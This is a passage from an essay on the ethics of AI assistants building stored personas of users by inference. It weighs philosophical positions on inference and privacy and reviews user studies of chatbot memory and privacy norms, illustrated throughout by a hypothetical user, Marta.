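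Brian both infers the fact and publicises it, and much of the intuitive objection may be to the publicity. Rumbold and Wilson therefore also consider Sherlock Holmes, who meets Annabel at a party and deduces the disorder from her stories. On their view, if Holmes knows that she is hiding something, he infringes her right to privacy by trying to work it out, even if he tells nobody. They admit that this result is surprising, but they accept it.

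They limit this duty in several ways:

- People often can't help drawing a conclusion. If a friend claims to have trained as a chef all summer and then serves a bad coq au vin, his guests can't avoid knowing the truth. Their duty not to find out lapses, but a duty not to tell others can remain.
- Other considerations can outweigh the right. Someone might tell the family that her sister has lost her job so that they can support her.
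- The duty applies only where there is reason to think the person wanted the fact kept private. Brian could publish Annabel's eye colour.

Mainz replies that the duty is still absurdly demanding. Suppose Tim already knows how owners of that truck vote, and knows that he can't stop himself from drawing the conclusion. He would then have some obligation to look away when Jones drives home, or to cover his ears when Jones talks about the truck, even though Jones wants to tell him.

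This objection is good against imposing the duty on neighbours but weaker against imposing it on providers, who can decide what their systems write down while still receiving users' messages. Jin and colleagues told their model to list only response preferences, and Anthropic keeps health out of Claude's memory by default.

Mainz also points out that on some accounts consent is an act of communication, so people can consent to more than they intended. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, imagine someone who thinks she is asking for coffee in a foreign language but asks the listener to paint her car. This may show that accidental waivers are possible. But on such an account, what someone waives depends on what her words convey. When Marta asks whether a medicine is safe with coffee, she conveys that she wants an answer, and few people would read her question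 as permission to find out whether she is pregnant.

Answering a question might still count as permission to draw an inference from the answer if everyone knew that such questions lead to such inferences. Mainz says that many people now know companies draw inferences from what they share online. But Wang and Feamster's experiment suggests that someone can know this in general without being able to predict a particular inference.

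The joint paper also gives a reason to consider who can foresee an inference. Munch and Mainz adopt a condition from the philosopher Renée Bolinger, under which a right has a justified scope only if people can in principle find out the facts that shape their duties. Otherwise, people who act in good faith bear an unfair share of the burden of mistakes. Munch and Mainz use this condition to argue that people may generally share facts about themselves even when these reveal something about others, and they take no position on whether inferences can violate privacy. But a similar concern for fairness supports Marta. The provider can find out what its system infers and ask her whether she minds. If failing to foresee an inference counted as waiving her right against it, she would bear the burden of a mistake she had little means of avoiding.

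### Does permission extend to whatever follows?

Mainz explains the waiver by saying that information is "closed under entailment", so someone who waives her right over some facts also waives it over whatever others infer from them. This doesn't fit Marta's case, because her four messages make a pregnancy probable at most and don't entail it. Munch and Mainz note that a deductive conclusion is in some sense already contained in its premises, while a statistical one is not. In his own paper, Mainz says that the type of inference makes no relevant difference. If so, he needs another reason why permission to hold the messages also covers the inferred pregnancy.

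Rumbold and Wilson describe a man who gives his neighbour a key to water the flowers in his back garden. The key also gives access to a swimming pool. If the neighbour swims there against the owner's wishes, he violates the owner's rights, even though he got the key honestly. Mainz could answer that the owner has a claim to the pool, whereas nobody owns a conclusion. That difference is real, but the example still shows that having legitimate access to something doesn't settle what a person may do with it.

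The argument from Nozick has a similar gap. If every step is innocent, the result may well be innocent. But the inference is one of the steps, and the two sides disagree about whether it is innocent. Tom's reasoning is logically correct, but that doesn't show he was morally free to do it.

Mainz extends his principle to people who disclosed nothing. Facebook could use friends' posts to infer the politics of someone who has never had an account. He argues that if this violates privacy, we all violate each other's privacy constantly, because we make similar guesses about our acquaintances. Since the person in this case waived nothing, the principle rests entirely on whether the company obtained its data legitimately, and Mainz concedes that Facebook's collection of users' phone contacts was questionable. Marta's persona could raise the same issue if the income that stops in autumn is her partner's.

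### Inferring a fact and taking it

If someone X-rays another person's safe to see what is inside, they plausibly violate that person's privacy. Munch (2021), in *Don’t Look*, a dissertation on the ethics of privacy, argues that there is no principled reason to judge statistical inferences differently. These take the following form:

- Most Fs are Gs.
- This person is an F.
- So this person is probably a G.

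Looking can justify a firm belief, while a statistical inference justifies only a degree of confidence. Munch therefore asks whether the reasons violating privacy is wrong apply only to firm beliefs. On one influential account, it is wrong because people need some control over how they present themselves to others. On another, it is wrong because others may misuse what they learn. Neither reason depends on certainty, since an employer who is 80% sure that Marta is pregnant might deny her a promotion just as readily as one who has read her medical file.

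Munch doesn't conclude that all statistical inferences violate privacy. Which ones do depends on what makes privacy violations wrong, and he leaves that question open. He suggests there may be a compelling case for banning algorithms that predict private facts when those who use them have no legitimate cause.

Mainz answers that the person with the X-ray device obtains information illegitimately and the analyst does not. This assumes that only the way someone acquired the original data matters, which Munch has given reasons to doubt. But comparing an inference to looking inside a safe is less persuasive when the inference is weak. For example, the model that Zaman and Garimella tested on ChatGPT histories guessed gender only somewhat better than a program that always answers "male". The complaint against such a guess is often that it's wrong or based on a stereotype.

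### Thinking, inquiring and storing

None of this answers the argument that thoughts alone violate no rights. Munch challenges that argument in his dissertation, arguing that the right to privacy may sometimes require people to suspend judgement about others' private affairs. He admits that this depends on controversial claims, including that people have enough direct control over their beliefs to do so.

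In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, Munch argues that people violate the right to privacy by inquiring, not by knowing. To inquire is to want the answer to a question and take steps towards it, such as gathering evidence or drawing inferences. In one example, Barrack hides a camera in Dough's house but never watches the footage. In another, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. Neither learns anything true, yet both seem to violate a right. Munch considers inquiry necessary for a violation but not sufficient, so a doctor can inquire into a patient's symptoms without violating the patient's privacy.

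This account helps with the problem of false personas, which Mainz sets aside. If Marta isn't pregnant, the provider hasn't learned a fact about her body, but it may still have wronged her by trying to find out, as Shoshana wronged Linda. The account also distinguishes a dinner guest who can't help noticing something from a provider that instructs a model to describe each user.

Munch argues that the right also covers steps that could form part of an inquiry, even if nobody took them to find anything out. He gives the example of someone playing with an X-ray machine who carelessly points it at a neighbour's house. His argument may also apply when a program writes the persona and no employee reads it.

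In *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy*, Lundgren (2026) rejects this account and argues that an action can violate the right to privacy if it substantially risks diminishing someone's privacy. Storing a guess could then violate the right even if nobody ever reads it, because a hacker might steal it or an employer might find it in a data export. Munch objected that an earlier version of this view doesn't explain the diary case, since Shoshana may reason so badly that there is almost no risk of her learning the truth. A true guess about Marta could be a violation on either account.

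Storage also weakens the defence that Mainz offers. A colleague who guesses that Marta is pregnant may soon forget it, but a persona is a written record that the provider keeps and supplies to later conversations. In the pickup example, Tim only reads the computer's output and forms a belief. Someone could agree that Tim's belief violates no right and still object if he kept a file on how each of his neighbours votes.

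### Norms for derived information

Nissenbaum compares data to a food chain, in which higher-order data, such as whether someone is pregnant, depend on lower-order data, such as what she buys. On this view, the disagreement is about which informational norms apply to the higher-order data, not about what the user waived.

One of her cases is Target, a US department store that analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Customers may accept that a shop records what they buy and still be shocked that it inferred a pregnancy. Another is sexual orientation, which Facebook could infer from a person's network of friends. Users chose what to post and knew that Facebook could see who their friends were, but might be appalled that it had worked out they were gay.

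Companies usually assume that a shop entitled to records of toiletry and vitamin purchases is also entitled to whatever it can infer from them, such as a customer's pregnancy. Nissenbaum thinks common sense supports the reverse. If the norms for one kind of information extend to the other at all, the norms for pregnancy should restrict what happens to the purchase records.

An inference can violate privacy even when every fact behind it was freely given, just as making a bomb is wrong even when each ingredient is harmless. Governments already take account of how information and materials can be misused. The United States restricted the flow of Social Security numbers once it became clear that criminals were using them for fraud. After terrorists had made bombs from the fertiliser ammonium nitrate, the US government proposed in 2011 that anyone buying more than a set amount should have to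 register.

Nissenbaum concludes that the norms governing a piece of information don't automatically apply to what is inferred from it, or the reverse. An evaluator should judge the flow of inferred information by its own five parameters, and then by the interests, values and purposes at stake. Logical or statistical soundness doesn't count in an inference's favour. If the norm is that Facebook learns a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, then inferring it is a prima facie breach, even if the user freely supplied the information behind the inference.

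Restricting the lower-order data has a practical limit. Marta's budget, her medicine question and her search for a flat together suggest a pregnancy. If each needed the same protection as a medical record, so would almost everything people tell an assistant. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, accept that AI inferences undermine any regulation that relies on categories of data alone. They recommend also considering who is involved and what they use the information for. A provider could then use Marta's budget to answer her question about it, but not to estimate whether she is pregnant.

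### Would this forbid ordinary insight?

A friend who sees Marta refuse a glass of wine may also guess that she is pregnant. Even if inferring a fact counts as receiving it, the provider's inference can violate privacy under Nissenbaum's theory without the friend's guess doing so, because norms depend on who the recipient is. Friends notice such things, and doctors are supposed to notice them. The norms mainly restrict what the friend does with the guess, such as telling Marta's manager.

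Some roles call for more restraint. Rumbold and Wilson quote the writer Jane Jacobs on Joe Cornacchia, a delicatessen owner who often held a dozen of his neighbours' keys for their guests to collect. He could have learned a lot by tracking who collected which key. His neighbours trusted him partly because he didn't consider it his business whom they let into their homes.

A more serious difficulty for the theory is that a flow needs a sender, but nobody sends the provider the information that Marta is pregnant. The provider infers it from messages it already has. Treating this inference as a flow is a reasonable extension of the theory, since otherwise a company could evade a norm against receiving a fact by deriving it, though Mainz would reject the extension. Nissenbaum and three colleagues were working on a further concept, the "origin" of data, because information type might no longer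 be enough to limit flows reliably.

### What decides the case of a stored persona

Both sides can object to a provider that deceives its users or misuses what it infers, and neither blames people for conclusions they can't avoid drawing. They disagree about whether permission to hold some facts is also permission to derive others. Mainz thinks it always is, if the holder obtained the facts legitimately. Rumbold and Wilson think it depends on what the person meant to reveal and what others had reason to think she wanted kept private. Nissenbaum thinks it depends on the norms for the derived fact.

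To defend storing a persona, a supporter of Mainz would also need the premise that anyone who may infer a fact may record and reuse it. Mainz doesn't argue for this premise, and it is false as a general rule. A doctor who infers that a patient is pregnant may write it in the patient's medical notes, but may not put it on a list for a pram seller.

The defence also depends on what "legitimately" means. If Marta gave the provider each message only so that the assistant could answer it, the provider arguably doesn't hold the messages legitimately for the purpose of describing her, and the Inference Principle doesn't apply. Mainz leaves open what legitimate possession requires. He would have reason not to include limits on purpose, because the principle would then permit only inferences the person had already allowed. But without such limits, the principle would let a provider that received a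 question about a medicine infer anything about the person who asked.

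## What inferences do users expect and accept?

In Nissenbaum's view, whether an inference breaches privacy depends on the norms people hold for the inferred fact. Many of these norms are unwritten. Researchers try to find them by describing information flows for people to judge, and some now do this for conversations with AI assistants.

### How researchers measure norms

Surveys often find that people worry about privacy, yet the same people readily hand over personal information. Sceptics conclude that they don't care very much about privacy. *Measuring Privacy* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2016) instead attributes the mismatch to general survey questions, which leave out the details that people's choices depend on.

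In a factorial vignette survey, 569 respondents rated short descriptions of information flows that varied in who received the information and how they used it. Both details strongly affected whether a flow of "sensitive" information met people's expectations. A standard classification of people as privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists or unconcerned made much less difference. Even the unconcerned thought that, on average, the flows did not meet expectations, and the groups largely agreed about what violated privacy. This agreement suggests that the ratings reflect shared norms as well as individual taste.

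*What Is It About Location?* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020) applied the method to inferences. About 1,400 people from a nationally representative US panel each rated 30 vignettes on a slider from −100 ("Definitely Not OK") to +100 ("Definitely OK"). In one vignette, an employer uses data from a mapping app to find out whether a person was at a liquor store and whether they have a drinking problem. The slider labels use "OK" because a norm concerns what people think should happen, which may differ from what they would prefer for themselves.

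The software drew each detail at random, so several changed at once from one vignette to the next. A regression then separated their effects:

rating = baseline + effect of recipient + effect of source + effect of place + … + error

Each effect is the average change in the rating when one value replaces another and the other details stay the same. For example, replacing a commercial service such as Yelp with the FBI raised the rating by about 46 points in the simplest version of the survey. Respondents don't have to explain their reasons, which people often find hard.

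Separate groups rated three versions, each with more detail than the last:

| What the vignettes described | Average rating | When the recipient was the FBI | When it was a commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, source and place | −28.7 | 0.0 | −47.1 |
| The same, plus how long the tracking lasted | −36.0 | −11.2 | −46.1 |
| The same, plus what the recipient inferred | −46.2 | −35.7 | −46.8 |

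Stating the inference lowered the average rating by a further 10 points, and the FBI's by 24. People objected more to longer tracking in the second version, but duration made almost no difference in the third, which stated the inference. Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that people who object to long tracking are mainly worried about what it reveals. The same may be true of people who object to an assistant keeping years of conversations.

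The researchers excluded between 10% and 16% of each group from the averages because these people hardly moved the slider or put nearly every vignette at one end. This removes careless respondents, but also anyone who sincerely objected to everything.

### Sharing chatbot conversations

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users to imagine that another organisation had received their conversations. Each person judged 30 vignettes, which varied in seven details. One might describe an insurance company receiving anonymised conversations about health to personalise advertising, without telling the user.

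The average appropriateness rating was 37.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Only three details, all of them transmission principles, had a detectable effect on the rating: whether anyone had informed the user, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying information. For a hospital that wanted to improve users' experience of AI, the estimated rating was about 41 with every safeguard in place and about 34 with none. The estimated rating was below the midpoint of 50 for every combination of details in the regression.

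Tran and colleagues emphasise informed consent, but their estimates give clearer support for informing users than for asking their consent. Failing to inform users lowered the rating by about 4 points, while asking for consent in advance was only 0.4 points better than just informing them, a difference that could easily be chance. The vignettes said that someone had asked for consent, but not that the user had agreed.

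The recipient and purpose made no detectable difference to users' ratings. Users rated sharing chats with a hospital much like sharing them with an insurance company, and training future AI models much like personalising advertising. This conflicts with the location survey, in which the recipient mattered most. Tran and colleagues suggest that users may object to anyone receiving their chats. Randomly combining details can also produce implausible vignettes, such as a hospital that wants the chats to fight terrorism, and people may then stop paying attention to the recipient and purpose. Every vignette described a transfer of conversations, so the ratings don't measure what users think of a provider drawing inferences from chats it already holds.

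A separate set of questions comes closer to that case. Users rated how willing they would be to give a chatbot access to various data in return for more personalised answers:

| Data | Average willingness (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 |
| Search history | 34.9 |
| Device | 21.4 |
| Email | 16.6 |

Offering a subscription worth $200 a month instead made little difference. On average, users accepted a chatbot learning from earlier chats but didn't want it to use their other digital data. They were also reluctant to let their chat history influence their social media. But opinions varied widely, and the survey questions were about access to data and didn't mention what a chatbot might infer from it.

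### Inferences from people's own conversations

Monteiro and colleagues studied inferences directly, with the tool they had built to derive facts from a person's ChatGPT history. The tool processed up to 100 recent conversations from each of 18 regular users and sorted its inferences into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Participants explored the results for about 15 minutes and picked one inference from each category that stood out to them. From the remaining inferences in each category, the tool then added the one it had scored as most sensitive. One participant had only one inference about relationships, so the total was 215.

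Most of the 18 participants were more curious than upset, and one compared the tool to a journal. Participants considered 77% of the inferences accurate. Their mean comfort rating was 3.97 out of 5, but 14 of them gave at least one inference a 1 or 2.

Comfort depended heavily on whether people expected the inference. The 82 inferences that were least intrusive and least surprising had a mean comfort rating of 4.82, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising and 1.74 for the 23 that were both intrusive and surprising. When the tool inferred that one woman might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected the system to reach it from her conversations. Fifteen participants raised similar concerns about how the system could have known something.

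People also objected to some inferences that they considered accurate. Twelve participants complained that information had crossed from one part of their life to another, which Monteiro and colleagues call context collapse. For example, someone who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Nine questioned whether the system needed the information, and five objected because the subject was sensitive. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), which studied 20 people using ChatGPT for software tasks, also reports that participants preferred memory limited to a project over memory of the person, although some welcomed any memory that helped.

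Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that they considered wrong and 15 that they considered right. For example, the tool treated a detail in a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant, and another person's single request as a habit. Participants generally distinguished between telling ChatGPT about themselves and giving it material for a task, and they resisted lasting conclusions drawn from task material. All of Marta's messages were requests for help with a task.

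### Who may use an inference

Participants also rated their comfort with three uses of each inference. The table gives the averages for all inferences and for the categories that people were least and most willing to share:

| Recipient and use | All inferences | Relationships | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
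| Third-party tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Even the nine people with the strongest general privacy concerns gave the platform an average of 3.56. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the platform, but not with advertisers or other companies. Some feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as a health condition. With third-party tools, people wanted to approve each action.

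Ratings for the platform differ greatly from those for the other two recipients, but the difference between advertisers and third-party tools may mean little. About half the participants found a tool that acts for them too abstract to distinguish from advertising, and 137 of the 215 inferences received the same rating for both. Each question also paired a recipient with a single use, so the ratings can't separate the effect of the recipient from the effect of the use.

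One participant found visible recommendations less intrusive than an assistant that changes how it talks to the user, which is what personalised alignment does. This is only one person's opinion, but it suggests that a rating for "improving conversations" may combine attitudes towards uses that people would judge differently if they considered them separately.

All 18 participants lived in the United States. They rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5 on average, and 15 used language models daily, so they may have been more relaxed about inferences than other people. They also saw the inferences under unusually favourable conditions, since they could trace each one to the messages behind it and the researchers saw only what participants chose to share. A user who discovers that a provider has been relying on an inference for months might react differently. The 215 inferences weren't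 a random sample. Participants selected about half and the tool chose the rest for their sensitivity, so the mean of 3.97 doesn't estimate how people feel about a typical inference.

### Can users anticipate an inference?

If surprise makes an intrusive inference much worse, it matters whether people can predict what a model will infer. Wang and Feamster tested this with 32 invented comments from the SynthPAI collection, each revealing one of eight attributes. Their 240 American participants each read four comments and rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute.

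On average, participants recognised the revealed attribute 48% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Only 8% recognised the attribute in all four comments, while 14% missed it every time. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

The researchers then told participants which attribute the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites prevented the inference. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% when given the same information. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details from prompts, succeeded with at most 24% of the comments in which it detected such details.

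Participants often changed the wording but left the clue in. In one comment, an invented taxi driver wrote that people respected him more for "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still inferred the job. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common strategy but worked only 37% of the time, compared with 67% for replacing a specific detail with a more general one. Wang and Feamster chose roughly equal numbers of successes and failures for this sample, so the percentages are useful only for comparing strategies.

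Marta would face a harder task than these participants, because nobody has told her which attribute to hide and the clues are spread across four conversations. The participants also knew the study was about inference, which probably made them more alert than they would be in everyday use. Choosing to send a message is therefore poor evidence that the sender accepts what a model can infer from it.

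The study is less informative about how much people care. After learning which attributes the comments revealed, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four, and 28% weren't concerned about any. The comments weren't about the participants, so Wang and Feamster treat these figures as a lower bound on concern.

### Is the personalisation worth it?

Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were more comfortable with inferences they found useful, and some said they would accept a little discomfort to save time. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) likewise describes users as weighing the benefits of memory against its risks, and reports that they want detailed control over it. This tradeoff depends on whether memory improves the answers.

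*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with 87 people who supplied their own ChatGPT queries and personal profiles. For each query, a model wrote one answer using relevant memories and another without them. The researchers selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, then asked each person which answer they would rather receive.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
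|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memory offered little or no advantage overall, and the more the model used it, the less people liked the result. The judgements were fairly noisy. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time. In the study, automated judges chose the answers with memory much more often than users did. A provider that relies on such judges could therefore overestimate how much profiling benefits its users.

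These preferences don't measure consent. Someone can like an answer and still object to how the provider learned the information used in it.

### Differences between countries

The vignette surveys, the study of people's own histories and the rewriting experiment all used American participants. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say that privacy norms vary drastically across cultures, but they don't measure this for chatbots. Wang and Feamster describe most earlier research on users of language models as small interview studies or surveys of a single country. Differences between single-country surveys could come from question wording as easily as from national norms.

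Participants in the PRISM-X experiment preferred stating their preferences to having a system infer them. They came from 52 countries, but Kirk and colleagues had drawn them from an earlier group that was disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking, so the result isn't representative of those countries' populations. The American chatbot surveys aren't representative of the United States either. For example, Tran and colleagues' sample had too many men, Democrats and graduates. Averages from such samples are weak evidence about the norms of ChatGPT users in India or Brazil.

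### Why comfort doesn't settle legitimacy

Users can "expect" an information flow in two senses: they can predict it, or they can consider it proper. Respondents in Tran and colleagues' survey tended to doubt that their chats would stay private, with an average agreement of 40 out of 100, but they also considered most sharing inappropriate. Evaluators who treated users' predictions as the norm would invite the gradual erosion that Diamantis warns about.

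Comfort is better evidence, because people tend to be uneasy when an information flow breaks a norm they hold. But they can also become comfortable with something they still consider wrong. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues thought help with emails was worth the intrusion on their personal boundaries, and was comfortable because they had "consented and signed away that violation". A high comfort rating from this person shows that they accept the trade-off, but not that they think the provider is entitled to the inference.

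Asking whether a flow is "OK" avoids some of this problem, but the answer may still depend on whose information it is. In a pilot for the location survey, vignettes about "you" scored about 8 points lower than vignettes about "a person". Martin and Nissenbaum acknowledge that researchers need better ways to encourage respondents to judge objectively.

Even a perfect measure of a norm would not show whether the norm is a good one, a question Martin and Nissenbaum explicitly set aside. Their FBI results illustrate why it matters. People were neutral about the FBI collecting location data when the vignettes gave few details. They liked it less when the vignettes mentioned how long the tracking lasted, and much less when they also stated what the FBI could infer, such as whether someone attended political protests. If people tolerate a practice less as they learn more about it, their initial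 tolerance does little to justify it. Users' comfort with an inference also doesn't show that it is acceptable to the other people they discuss. A woman may be happy for an assistant to infer that her marriage is in trouble, but her husband has an interest in that inference too.

Users' discomfort doesn't settle whether a flow of information is appropriate. A doctor, for example, can be right to report a dangerous infection against the patient's wishes. Users' judgements help establish which norm exists and whether a flow departs from it, but deciding whether that norm should prevail requires Nissenbaum's three-layer evaluation.

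## Does building a persona across conversations break the norms of disclosure?

People have long-standing norms for what they tell a pharmacist, a bank clerk or a friend. An assistant takes questions that would once have gone to all three, so an evaluator has to decide which norms applied when Marta sent her messages before judging what a provider does with them.

### Which context governs a chat with an assistant?

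One answer is to apply the norms of the human relationship that the conversation resembles. Marta's question about the medicine would then fall under the norms for pharmacists, and her budget under those for financial advisers. Many people do consult assistants as they would a professional. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied ChatGPT histories from India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, where people who struggle to see a doctor use the assistant as an informal "digital doctor". Their classifier found personal health information in 21% of the conversations. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) reports that some people with mental health disorders told language models things they did not feel comfortable telling their therapists.

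However, providers have not taken on a professional's duties. According to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), chats lack the legal protections of clinical care, courts can demand them as evidence, and terms of service let companies share and train on them. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) makes a similar point about chatbots' legal advice, which isn't covered by lawyers' ethical rules or privilege. A norm of confidentiality may still exist, because norms can be stricter than the law. But some people confide in an assistant because it isn't a professional. One interviewee in *Engagement-Optimized Care* valued "a feeling of complete lack of judgment". Someone who speaks freely because nobody is judging her has good reason to object to a persona, since it records an opinion of her.

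The answer also depends on which relationship the evaluator uses as a comparison. A family doctor is supposed to connect this month's nausea with last month's sick leave, and a friend may remember everything, but a pharmacist may never see the customer again.

A second answer is to treat the assistant as a tool, like a search engine. Tran and colleagues found that 96% of the ChatGPT users they surveyed used it to search for information. These users rated their chats as more sensitive than emails and less sensitive than phone calls, with no detectable difference from their browsing history. But the norms for search engines are disputed. Nissenbaum thinks that search companies should be as discreet as librarians, while in practice they infer a great deal about their users. The comparison also understates what people disclose to chatbots. *A Conditional Companion* points out that chatbot users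 describe their struggles outright and in detail. Some of Marta's requests are closer to using a word processor, and few people expect a word processor to write a description of its user.

The third possibility is that new norms are still forming. Akbulut and colleagues asked 992 people whether various interactions with chatbots were acceptable, before and after a five-day experiment. Approval of sharing intimate information with an AI system rose by 0.74 points on their rating scale, more than approval of seeking friendship (0.47), care (0.45) or advice (0.17). Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't rule out that some of the change came from answering the same questions twice. But if a few days' use can shift people's views this much, what they accept later will partly depend on what providers have accustomed them to. Without a settled norm, users also lose the presumption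 against new practices that normally protects them.

For most of the flows below, the choice among the three answers makes less difference than it seems to. Pharmacists, bank clerks, librarians and word processors don't combine what a person says in different areas of life into one description of her. A close friend does, and someone who uses an assistant as a companion may want it to do the same. For other users, all three answers fit a modest norm that an assistant may use what someone tells it for a task in that task and in later tasks in the same area of life.

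Zaman and Hoque propose a stricter rule, an "implicit norm of ephemerality" under which health details stay within one chat. They didn't ask whether users held this norm, and Tran and colleagues' respondents were fairly willing to let a chatbot learn from earlier chats. The complaints about context collapse that Monteiro and colleagues recorded give more support to a limit that keeps information within one area of life.

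### Six flows

The table shows how this norm applies to Marta's case. It lists a persona as a flow of information from the provider to the later conversations that use it. The example of released logs comes from WildChat.

| Flow | Subject | Sender and recipient | Information type | Transmission principle | Use | Prima facie breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original disclosure | Marta | Marta to the provider | A question about a medicine | In return for an answer | Answering her | No |
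| Response-preference persona | Marta | Provider to its assistant in later chats | "Prefers short answers" | Saved without asking | Styling answers | Slight at most |
| Unrestricted persona pooled across areas of life | Marta and her partner | Provider to its assistant in later chats | Probable pregnancy, income, housing | Saved without asking | Any later answer | Yes |
| Persona used to train a shared model | Marta and perhaps her partner | Assistant service to the provider's model developers | The persona and her requests | Allowed unless she opts out | Improving answers for everyone | Yes |
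| Research on released chat logs | A WildChat visitor and people they mention | Site operators to any researcher | Whole conversations | Agreement to publication | Studying chats or building personas | No for studying the visitor's chats, yes for linking them into a persona |
| Onward transfer | Marta | Provider to advertisers or outside tools | Lines from the persona | Without asking each time | Selling, booking, emailing | Yes |

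A provider may argue that there are no breaches, either because the information never left the company or because users agreed. An evaluator has to answer that objection before weighing these breaches.

### "The information never left the company"

Marta sent her messages to the provider, and the provider still has them, so the sender and recipient are the same. The flow may still have changed in other ways. When supporters of putting court records online argued that the records were public either way, Nissenbaum replied that an evaluator must compare all five parameters for paper files in a courthouse and digital files on the internet. She makes the same point about video cameras in public places. People on camera can't see who is watching them, as they could in person, so the flow is no longer reciprocal.

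A persona changes at least two parameters. The information type changes because Marta asked about a medicine, and the persona records that she is probably pregnant. The transmission principle changes because she shared the information in return for an answer, and the assistant keeps it for later conversations, whatever they are about. Marta also loses reciprocity, because she can read all of the assistant's answers but not all of its conclusions about her.

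The type of information can change even without much inference. In an example that Zaman and Hoque disguised to protect the user, someone asked about a passing illness and ChatGPT's memory recorded that the "User experiences a persistent dry cough". They argue that memory selectively turns temporary symptoms into lasting traits, but their figures only partly support this. High-risk health information appeared in 3.6% of conversations and 3.6% of memory entries, so it was no more common in memory. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory. ChatGPT apparently leaves many symptoms out of memory, and the problem is how it words the ones it keeps.

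The claim about the recipient is also doubtful, because it treats a large company as a single party. A supermarket may run both a pharmacy counter and an insurance desk. Customers would object if the pharmacist's notes reached the insurance desk, even though the notes stayed within the company. Malkin suggests that evaluators define recipients by their roles, which would also make the counter and the desk separate recipients.

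The defence is much stronger for a response-preference persona. "Prefers short answers" describes how Marta wants the service to work, and the provider uses it to deliver that service, much as a waiter remembers how a regular customer likes her coffee.

### "Users agreed to the terms"

In January 2026, OpenAI advised people not to enter anything they wouldn't want ChatGPT to remember, as Dash and colleagues recorded in screenshots. That advice helps a user who is about to type a secret, but not Marta, who never typed that she was pregnant. To prevent the inference, she would have had to withhold four ordinary requests.

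Consent also requires some understanding of what one is agreeing to. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Some said they could delete their data by closing the browser or telling the chatbot to delete it. Two were mistaken about who owns ChatGPT, including one who called it "the Google ChatGPT". A person who doesn't know which company receives her information has hardly agreed to that company's use of it. Kaleva and colleagues also summarise *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), a study of 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support, many of whom wrongly assumed that US medical privacy law applied.

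Nissenbaum writes that "choosing is not mere picking". She is discussing raw data such as mouse clicks, which mean nothing to the person who produces them, but her point also applies to inferences that a user can't foresee. The terms may give the provider legal permission without giving Marta a real choice.

The defence is stronger if consent comes later and is more specific. Suppose the assistant showed Marta the line "probably pregnant" and she chose to keep it. The system would then have her informed permission to save it, and few people would call that a breach. But by then the system has already made the guess, and asking about it could hurt someone who has just had a miscarriage or reveal the guess to a partner who can see the screen. A provider could avoid this by asking earlier whether it may combine what she says on different subjects, with realistic examples of what it might conclude.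 Even then, Marta could consent only for herself, and the persona also includes her partner's income.

### What personalisation does for users, and to them

An evaluation of interests has to include what users gain. The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind is useful here because it included a control group, whose model had no memory between sessions. The other two groups' models drew on earlier conversations or on the questionnaire.

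Participants noticed the personalisation, but it brought few measurable benefits. All three groups found their chatbot more useful and competent as the days passed, and neither kind of personalisation sped this up. People didn't feel closer to a model that remembered them. On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the advice than the control group was. The memory group's model had no memories yet, so the difference may come from the instructions that Akbulut and colleagues gave the personalised models.

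The feared harms were mostly small or absent as well. The personalised groups didn't regret their disclosures more, find the chatbot creepier or accept more bad suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After five days, people in both the memory group and the control group were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, so memory wasn't the cause. The questionnaire group showed no such drop. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model with a ready-made profile of someone feels more like a machine and so is a less tempting substitute for a friend, though they didn't test this.

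The most important result for privacy is that the estimated number of personal disclosures rose by about 0.6 in the control group and 1.0 in the memory group from the first session to the fifth. The memory group did not report more intimate conversations. If this effect is real, memory leads people to reveal more without noticing, which gives the provider a fuller persona. But the evidence is weak, because this was one of many exploratory comparisons and the difference in average disclosures (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance.

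The experiment weakens the assumption that a fuller persona makes an assistant much more useful, at least for relationship advice over a week. It didn't cover models that act on their own guesses.

### Would people stop asking about health or law?

If profiling made people avoid assistants, as fear of exposure can make patients avoid doctors, it would defeat the purpose of assistants too.
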